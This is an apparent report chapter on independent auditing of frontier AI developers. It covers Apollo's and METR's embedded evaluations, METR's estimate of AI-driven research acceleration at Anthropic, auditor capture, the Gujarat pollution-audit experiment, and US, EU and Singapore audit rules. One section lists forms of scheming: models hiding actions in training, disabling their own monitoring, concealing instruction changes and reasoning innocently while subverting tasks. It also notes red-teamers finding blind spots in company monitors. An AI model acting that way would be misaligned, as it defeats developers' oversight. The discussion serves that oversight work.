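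Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee told it in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

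The rule on conversations is defensible, since one engineer may misremember or speak without authority, and financial auditors also ask for written representations. But financial auditors collect those in addition to what they hear in interviews, while OpenAI can use its attestation to decide whether an awkward admission is published at all. If an engineer said that managers ignored a warning from the monitoring system, and no record of it existed, the public might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

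By the open letter's standard, Anthropic has done better than OpenAI on access. It does worse on commercial ties, at least with one evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Accenture is the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the letter rules out that kind of business relationship. Both companies use several evaluators and can redact evidence. OpenAI's agreement with METR also provides for direct testing of unreleased models, which METR's main assessment of Anthropic lacked.

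No results from the November agreements had appeared on METR's front page by 5 December. If Apollo's four months began when OpenAI signed, its work would run until mid-March 2027.

### Testing a developer's claims one by one

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims a developer makes about safety. The focus is on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. The table lists the four claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI, with an example of what might count against each.

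| Claim | Evidence that could count against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers | Training tasks in which models earned higher scores by hiding what they had done |
| Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion | A scenario in which a model disables its own monitoring |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A log in which a model conceals a change to its instructions |
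| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A model that subverts a task while its written reasoning looks innocent |

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. OpenAI might search its logs and find no attempts, but the logs would look the same if the monitors had missed them. If the monitors catch each attempt independently with probability d, the chance that they miss all k attempts is (1 − d)ᵏ. Monitors that catch half of attempts would miss all of five only about 3% of the time, so a clean record would be fairly good evidence. If they catch one in ten, they would miss all five 59% of the time.

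It is optimistic to assume that monitors catch or miss each incident independently, because a model that had found one blind spot could use it repeatedly. METR reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also spent three weeks. An assessor should therefore measure what share of incidents the monitors catch before treating a lack of alerts as reassuring.

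In claim-based work, someone has to choose the claims, so an assessor may confirm them all and still overlook a danger that nobody thought to make a claim about. METR's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this weakness by having METR look for failures that the existing tests and monitors may have missed.

### One assessment in detail: is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside assessment of a frontier company so far. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps to build its successors faster, companies and regulators have less time to check each one.

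METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting well before the company announced employee-like access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive the chance to try unreleased models itself.

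The team's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. For example, if the score rose 10 points a year before then and 19 points a year after, the ratio would be 1.9. The estimates varied with the analysis.

| Analysis | Pace of improvement compared with the earlier period |
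|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions, such as how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, drawing on other evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the team accepted "about twice" as the best description. That figure applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on open-ended work might be slower.

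METR then had to decide how much of the speed-up was due to AI. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as a cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and could now try far more of them, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the company's pace doubled and the causes simply add up, it would have worked at roughly 1.2 times its old speed without AI's contribution.

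METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The public version of the August risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. One of Anthropic's indicators came to 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold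 for "dramatic acceleration".

### What the redactions did

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative but did not change the main conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further.

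As a result, outsiders can examine the case for the benchmark figure of 1.9, but they cannot fully check the overall judgement or the 80%. This matters more because METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same documents might have reached a different number. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

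Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. The argument has some force even for people who do not care about Anthropic's profits, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen any dangerous acceleration. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because almost any detail about how a leading company works could help a competitor.

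A confidential audit can still have value. Financial auditors also keep their working papers private, but regulators can inspect the papers and investors can sue the auditors. In January, Brundage and colleagues were still proposing a comparable "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. A second group of reviewers, bound by confidentiality, could have read the full report and said publicly whether they agreed with METR. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful version, in which Congress would subpoena the evidence.

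The assessment went beyond assurance level AAL-1 in depth of access, but it took about 27 person-weeks, covered one question and depended on records that Anthropic supplied. It fell well short of the company-wide examination that AAL-2 requires.

### Can evaluators stay independent of their hosts?

The pledges also revived doubts about the evaluators' independence. Huo (2026) reported these doubts, along with doubts about the state of the science, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they are judging may come to share their assumptions, want their approval or hope to be hired by them. Accountants and bank regulators have long worried about this kind of capture, which can happen without bribery or bad faith.

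Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who would normally count as having a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

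METR's record is the best evidence against the charge about social ties. It has faulted Anthropic's survey, called the company's argument about misalignment far from adequate, and published its view that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold. A captured reviewer would probably have been less critical. Still, in all three of the reviews described here, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The risk may really have been low, or METR's staff may find it easier to criticise a method than to tell people they know that their company is dangerous. Three reviews are too few to determine which explanation is right.

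The complaint about staffing is harder to answer. If six evaluators spent one minute on each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, they would need more than 600 years of ordinary working time. They cannot rely on a random sample either, because the search found only four serious incidents. They have to use AI to find such incidents, and if that AI is Claude, they depend on the system they are assessing. A larger team would help, but evaluators also need tools that the company did not build.

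Anthropic and OpenAI can end their arrangements with outside assessors, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors over findings it dislikes, because the law requires supervision. Ending an arrangement after a critical report would look bad, which is some deterrent, but a company under enough commercial pressure might do it anyway.

Keeping evaluators outside the companies would not solve these problems. They would still know people in the industry, and they would learn much less. It is also easier to limit evaluators' social ties to a company than to get them access. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, and the open letter's call for several evaluators would make it harder for one group's loyalties to determine the overall assessment. The letter also treats embedding as an addition to other scrutiny,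 so critics with no obligations to the company would still have a role. Over time, outsiders will get better evidence about capture than social ties provide, by seeing whether an evaluator that rejects a company's main conclusion still has access a year later.

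## Who pays, chooses and licenses the auditor

An evaluator who loses access to a company after a critical report also loses income if the company was paying for the work. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, but most auditors depend on fees, and the organisation they audit usually chooses them and pays those fees.

### The price of an unwelcome report

Suppose a frontier developer pays an audit firm $400,000 a year, and the firm hopes to keep the contract for another five years, worth $2 million. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the firm $800,000 on average. A softened report carries a different risk, because somebody may expose it. A firm that cared only about money would report honestly if

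chance of exposure × penalty > added chance of losing the client × future fees

The penalty (fines, damages and lost business together) would have to exceed $16 million if the chance of exposure were 5%, but only $1.6 million if it were 50%.

Auditors can also soften a report without meaning to. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that people cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

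### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues ran the best experiment on this conflict, with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and air, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

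Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work, although the formal rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

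The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 of them under the old rules and put 233 under new ones for two years, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
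- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the best half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

Gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings

They averaged the gaps for water and for air separately, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly would score zero.

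Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. In that group, 29% of audit readings were false passes, in which the auditor reported pollution below the legal limit and the back-check found it above. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because such readings would attract less attention. Under the new rules, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a drop of about 80%.

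About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, which is strong evidence that the terms of the work, rather than a few bad firms, caused the false reports.

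The four changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, and the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the old price, so an auditor would still have earned more by inventing numbers. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

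### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old audit system already had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a licence. Legislators tend to choose these safeguards first, but in Gujarat they did not stop auditors from passing plants that should have failed. Legislators writing AI audit laws should therefore be wary of relying on a licence alone.

The full package would be easiest to apply to simple audits of common products. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, for example, cover many employers and use a fixed formula. The city could charge employers a fee, assign each one an auditor and have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios from the raw data. A made-up or miscalculated ratio would then be easy to catch.

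Audits of frontier AI companies are harder to back-check than pollution audits in Gujarat, where a back-checker could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and compare the result with a legal limit. No instrument measures the chance that a model will deceive its developer, so two honest teams with the same documents could disagree about it. A second team could still rerun the tests, reread a sample of the logs and check whether the report left out evidence, but it would need the same access as the first team, which brings back the problem of secrecy.

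Random back-checks are also less likely to catch an auditor with few clients. If each of an auditor's 15 plants has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who fakes every report has a 3.5% chance of escaping them all (0.8 to the power of 15). An AI auditor with three clients would have a 51% chance. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), there are roughly five frontier labs, so a regulator could repeat part of every audit and would have little reason to rely on a random sample.

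The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished plants, and more honest AI audits might change little if nobody could act on them. The researchers in Gujarat could check whether the reform had worked by measuring pollution afterwards, but nobody can measure how far an audit has reduced the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is for a regulator to assign an auditor to each developer, which would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one. Gujarat had 42 similar audit firms in the first year, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier AI company, and they are good at different things. Assigning them at random might send specialists in model internals to examine a company's security. A milder remedy would let the company choose from a list but allow only the regulator to dismiss the auditor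 or refuse to renew the contract, so that the auditor could deliver bad news without risking next year's fee.

Alternatively, the company's board could hire the auditor. In American listed companies, an audit committee of independent directors must appoint the financial auditor and set the fee, so that the managers who prepared the accounts do not choose who checks them. This costs little, but the directors still owe loyalty to the company, and a damaging report hurts its shareholders too.

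Pooled funding separates the auditor's income from any one client. Each developer would pay a levy into a central fund, which would pay the auditors. Somebody would have to set the rate, because auditors will skip work if it is too low, as they did in Gujarat, and developers will pay for unnecessary work if it is too high. The Gujarat experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers had raised the money themselves. A large developer might also object to subsidising its smaller rivals' audits, although charging by revenue or computing power would be reasonable because bigger companies take longer to audit.

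Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between an auditor and the companies it audits. In the United States, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company if one of the company's top finance officers worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. Without such a rule, an auditor might go easy on a future employer. But many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked at the companies that build them. A two-year ban on joining an auditor would rule out some of the best candidates and leave their knowledge badly out of date by the time they could start. A shorter ban that only stopped them from auditing their former employer would do less damage.

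Compulsory rotation has a similar drawback, because a new team has to learn how the company works. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of rotation after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but Congress did not adopt it.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships with the company before an assessment starts and to document how they manage conflicts. A reader who learns that an evaluator is also a major customer of the company knows to be careful, but not how much to discount the findings. Disclosure therefore works best when someone, such as a regulator or the board, can reject the auditor after reading it.

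Liability would make auditors pay for careless or dishonest reports. Advocates of AI audits often mention Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But the example also shows that liability can fail to deter, since the prospect of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. Liability is also less of a deterrent to a small non-profit, which would go bankrupt after paying a tiny fraction of the damages from a catastrophe. It might have to buy insurance it cannot afford, or fill its reports with disclaimers. Courts could limit these effects by holding auditors liable only for negligence or fraud, and by leaving most of the liability for harm with the developer.

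The idea of an "auditor of auditors" comes from American accounting. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation. It decides who may audit listed companies, inspects those auditors' work, and investigates and fines them. An AI version could reopen an auditor's files, including any evidence redacted from the public report, which would raise the chance of exposure in the formula above.

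A body like this would need some of the same scarce experts as the auditors, and AI companies could try to influence it too. It would also leave the underlying conflict of interest in place. American companies still choose and pay their auditors, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Governments could avoid the fee problem by doing the audits themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, because there are so few frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. That depends on the government hiring enough capable people and on politicians not interfering with their work. Government auditors would have no client to lose, but they may fear embarrassing a minister who has promised an AI boom.

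### What Illinois, California and Virginia require

Earlier American laws on frontier AI, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, mostly make developers disclose how they manage risks. Illinois has now added independent verification, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The state's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July, after it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September, and Virginia has ordered a study.

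| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Independent verification organisations and anyone who offers or conducts an AI audit | Nobody yet; a legislative commission studies how to license auditors |
| Timing | In force on 1 January 2027, with yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Signed on 9 September 2026; working groups are to develop the standards | A licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |
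| Access and publication | The Act sets requirements for both | SB 813 provides for standards and procedures; AB 1405 sets rules on transparency | For the study to consider |
| Enforcement | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Unregistered auditors may not offer or conduct AI audits | None |

Illinois requires large developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They must also publish a framework every year that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their systems and handle the risks of using models internally, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026). The summary also lists requirements to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, rules on how long developers keep audit results, and an exemption for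 some information from the state's freedom of information act.

A compliance audit can only be as demanding as the rules it checks against. If a developer promises in its framework to "take appropriate steps" when a model becomes dangerous, it could keep that promise while doing little. Committing to a specific test and threshold would make the developer more likely to fail the audit, so developers have a reason to stay vague.

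Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue under it. The maximum fine for a first violation is about the price of one AAL-2 audit, and even a $3 million fine is at most 0.6% of the revenue of any company the law covers. A developer that cared only about the fine might risk breaking the law, but one preparing to sell shares or seeking government contracts would have more to lose from the publicity.

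California's laws regulate the auditors. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that SB 813 creates a framework for verification organisations, while AB 1405 establishes a public register and standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to write the standards under SB 813. The coalition, an advocacy group, testified on the California bills and helped word the Illinois bill.

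Registration will tell California who is conducting AI audits, whereas New York City keeps no list of approved auditors for its hiring law. But registration doesn't prove competence, which accreditation under ISO standards is supposed to establish. The working groups will largely determine how demanding the register is. If AI companies and their existing auditors dominate the discussions, they may write standards that suit the work they already do.

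Broadly, none of the three states takes the choice of auditor away from the company. In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules. California's standards could restrict this choice, and other governments are likely to watch them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 have consequences for AI governance across the United States and abroad. Illinois has reserved AI regulation for the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a city such as Chicago could not add stricter audit rules.

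### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Each company must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The audit covers duties such as assessing the risks the service poses to elections or children. Because these duties extend to the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, auditors have to examine some AI systems, though not whole AI companies.

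The platform chooses its auditor, within limits set by the Act. The auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before or after it. The fee cannot depend on the result, and no auditor may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform then has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it will not. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, with confidential parts removed if necessary. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. For a company with a turnover of $500 million, the maximum would be $30 million, ten times the largest fine in Illinois.

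Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, most of them written by large accounting firms. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion, so paid auditors are evidently willing to fail their clients at least sometimes. A negative opinion is less severe than it sounds, because an auditor must give one if the platform has failed even one duty. Readers also cannot tell from the reports how many failures the auditors missed or played down. Researchers in Gujarat could tell only by sending a second team to repeat the auditors' measurements, and the Act has no routine check of this kind.

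### The White House Accord

At federal level, the main American commitment is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

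- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
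- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start.

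Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an independent assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could claim to have kept its commitment whether it invited six specialists to examine its records for months and publish their findings or gave a two-week contract to the consultants who had designed its controls. The accord also has no rule against business ties like Accenture's with Anthropic. Desai would profit from a stricter definition, but the omissions are clear from the accord's text.

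The same gap existed in 2023, when seven AI companies promised the White House that independent experts would carry out part of their security testing. O'Brien and Miller reported that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Three years later, the new accord goes further by describing how outside assessors should fit into the company and who should read their reports, but it leaves the same question open.

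Supporters of self-regulation see the accord differently. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard, but with questions still to answer. Companies' own standards can change as fast as the technology, and a premature legal definition could lock in a poor kind of audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, a report for Axios, summarised the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". One test of which view is right would be whether the companies agree on a definition strict enough to disqualify some of the assessors they already use.

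### Federal bills

Congress has considered firmer rules. Senator John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act, introduced in 2024, would direct NIST to develop voluntary guidelines for outside assessors. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a government testing programme before deploying advanced systems. According to Duball, Congress was at an impasse at the end of September 2026, and Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the proposals of an earlier congressional task force obsolete. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers other federal and state proposals and plans from industry.

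The Institute for Security and Technology has examined a framework for federal oversight that centres on compulsory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would have almost no power over developers. The framework relies on liability for severe harm as its backstop.

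A federal law could also weaken the states' rules. Members of Congress have already tried to override state AI laws, and a future attempt, if it succeeds, could cancel the Illinois audits before they begin.

### Are there enough auditors?

Opponents of mandates argue that if a law requires audits when few good auditors exist, companies will hire poor ones and the public will trust the results. One audit published under New York's hiring law gives this argument some support, because it was based on scores from a random-number function. Training more auditors will not by itself produce better methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Concern about poor audits led the EU to limit outside assessment under its AI Act for now. The Act's preamble notes that certifiers' experience is in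 product safety, where the risks are different.

Auditing the frontier companies would take fairly few people. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question. If a thorough yearly audit covered ten questions of that size, it would take about 270 person-weeks, or about six people working full-time, and five companies would need about 30 people. Finding 30 people with the right skills and no disqualifying ties to the industry would be hard, but Illinois has allowed about 18 months between signing its law and the first audits. A mandate that covered every employer with hiring software, or every high-risk system in Europe, would need far more auditors, though many could do simpler work.

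The reply to the shortage argument is that demand creates supply. People won't train as AI auditors or start firms unless they expect clients, so waiting for a mature profession could mean waiting indefinitely. The Transparency Coalition thinks a licensing law could make Virginia a good place for new verification organisations. Gujarat offers better evidence. Once the fee covered the cost of the work and left a small profit, more auditors volunteered in both years than the experiment could use.

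But Gujarat had plenty of auditors under the old rules too. The mandate created a busy market in cheap reports, because plants wanted a document that satisfied the regulator and nobody checked whether it was true. A mandate produces good auditors only if buyers or regulators can tell good work from bad. Illinois has put its emergency management agency in charge of guidance under the new law. Before the first audits begin in 2028, the agency could propose a minimum amount of work for each audit and arrange for a second team to repeat part of it.

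## Partnerships that run assurance programmes

Illinois's emergency management agency has a legal role in auditing frontier AI, but it probably has no staff who could repeat a test of a frontier model. A university or specialist firm may have such staff but no authority to demand access, and it often has no real system to practise on. Governments, companies and research bodies have therefore set up joint programmes to run tests that none of them could run alone.

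### What each partner brings

Suppose the county benefits office joins four other organisations for a year to test its chatbot's Spanish service.

| Partner | What it brings | What it probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits office | A real system, its logs and staff who know the rules | A better service and no embarrassing headlines |
| A university team | Skill in testing | Real data and results it can publish |
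| A charitable foundation | Money | Visible results before the grant ends |
| A state regulator | Legal authority to demand the vendor's records | Evidence it can use with other vendors |
| A standards body | A neutral place to meet | A method that others will adopt |

These aims can clash, so before the first test the partners need to agree on how the university can use the logs and who owns the test questions. The logs contain claimants' names and accounts of violence at home, so the county might require the university to analyse them on county computers and take away only totals. The university will want to reuse the test questions, but the vendor will want to use them to fix its system, which would make them unsuitable for a second test.

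Partners will find it harder to agree on what to publish after the results are in. If the office can withdraw its consent after seeing a score of 86%, the public will hear only about the good results. The partners could agree that the university may publish any result after giving the vendor 60 days to fix problems.

Somebody also has to update the questions when the benefit rules change, even long after the grant ends. Researchers at Bristol and Antwerp could not keep their transparency toolkit current and approached possible partners about maintaining it, according to RAi UK. Arranging maintenance would have been easier while the project still had money.

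### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

The Singapore regulator IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025, pairing companies that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. IMDA counted 17 deployers and 16 testers. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports more than 100 participants in total, from ten industries.

The organisers wanted to shift attention from the safety of models to the reliability of the products built on them. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that a hospital may tolerate far fewer invented facts than a company's internal helpdesk. A product that connects a language model to existing databases can also fail in more places, as the benefits office found with its out-of-date search tool.

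Five ground rules followed from this. The application had to use at least one large language model or multimodal model. It had to be in use or moving towards deployment, which excluded prototypes. The testers had to run technical tests instead of reviewing procedures, and had to test the whole application. They also had to belong to a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the system. This last rule is stricter than Kim and colleagues' definition of a third party.

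The organisers published a main report and 17 case studies on 29 May 2025. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, one lesson was that human experts are essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results. The organisers also advised companies to focus on the risks that matter in their own setting, to expect to create their own test data, and to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. In the benefits office, a tester who looked at the documents the search tool fetched would have found the old payment rates without working backwards from wrong answers.

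The pilot also led to IMDA's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary testing guidelines. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the first version covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

In July 2025, the organisers turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Its entry in the OECD's policy database, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), lists three risks beyond those four: harm to health and safety, lack of human oversight, and breaches of regulations. Each test lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report. Completing a test does not give a company regulatory approval.

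To enter, an application must add something new to what the organisers already know. This rule is sensible for developing methods with limited effort, but it might exclude a second benefits chatbot, even though its users need accurate answers just as much. It might also exclude a retest of the first chatbot after repairs, which would show whether the programme had helped.

The pilot's organisers wanted it to produce material for future testing standards, the foundations of a market for assurance, and ideas for testing software. They could achieve all three without any of the 17 applications becoming more reliable.

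The companies also volunteered, so their results may not be typical. If half of all applications had a serious fault, and companies with a faulty application were half as likely to volunteer as the others, even a perfect tester would find faults in only a third of the applications it tested.

IMDA is not a wholly neutral convenor, because it wants businesses to adopt generative AI and said at the launch that it hoped to grow the local and international markets for third-party assurance. Testing firms can meet customers through the Sandbox, so they may not want a reputation for harsh reports. But IMDA would gain little from a market in worthless tests, because an embarrassing failure could put companies off AI altogether.

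### Confiance.ai and its European successor

The French programme Confiance.ai dealt mainly with AI in critical systems, such as those in aircraft, cars and factories. Companies including Airbus, Renault and Thales brought engineering problems, which their engineers worked on with public research institutes.

The programme produced an audit method and a catalogue of tools and use cases. According to RAi UK, the tools vary in maturity, but the partners tested each one on at least one use case. A single use case is weak evidence that a tool will work on others. A tool that finds faults in photographs of welds may be useless for spotting pedestrians, and a buyer would want to see it work on a problem its makers had not chosen.

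Audits of such systems can start from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work safely. For a camera that inspects welds, these might include the type of steel, the lighting and the distance from the joint. An auditor can check whether the tests cover the full range of conditions and what happens outside it, such as when a lamp fails. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits this idea with significant progress in assessing traditional machine learning. The approach works less well for large language models because nobody can list everything people will use them for. For example, claimants can type anything, even if the county tells them to ask only about benefits.

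The European Trustworthy AI Association now continues the work. It brings together researchers, industry and standards writers, sets up joint projects on industrial problems, and aims to propose text for future standards once its members broadly agree. The French audit method could then become part of the criteria that other auditors use. But, as with California's working groups, the companies involved may favour practices they already follow.

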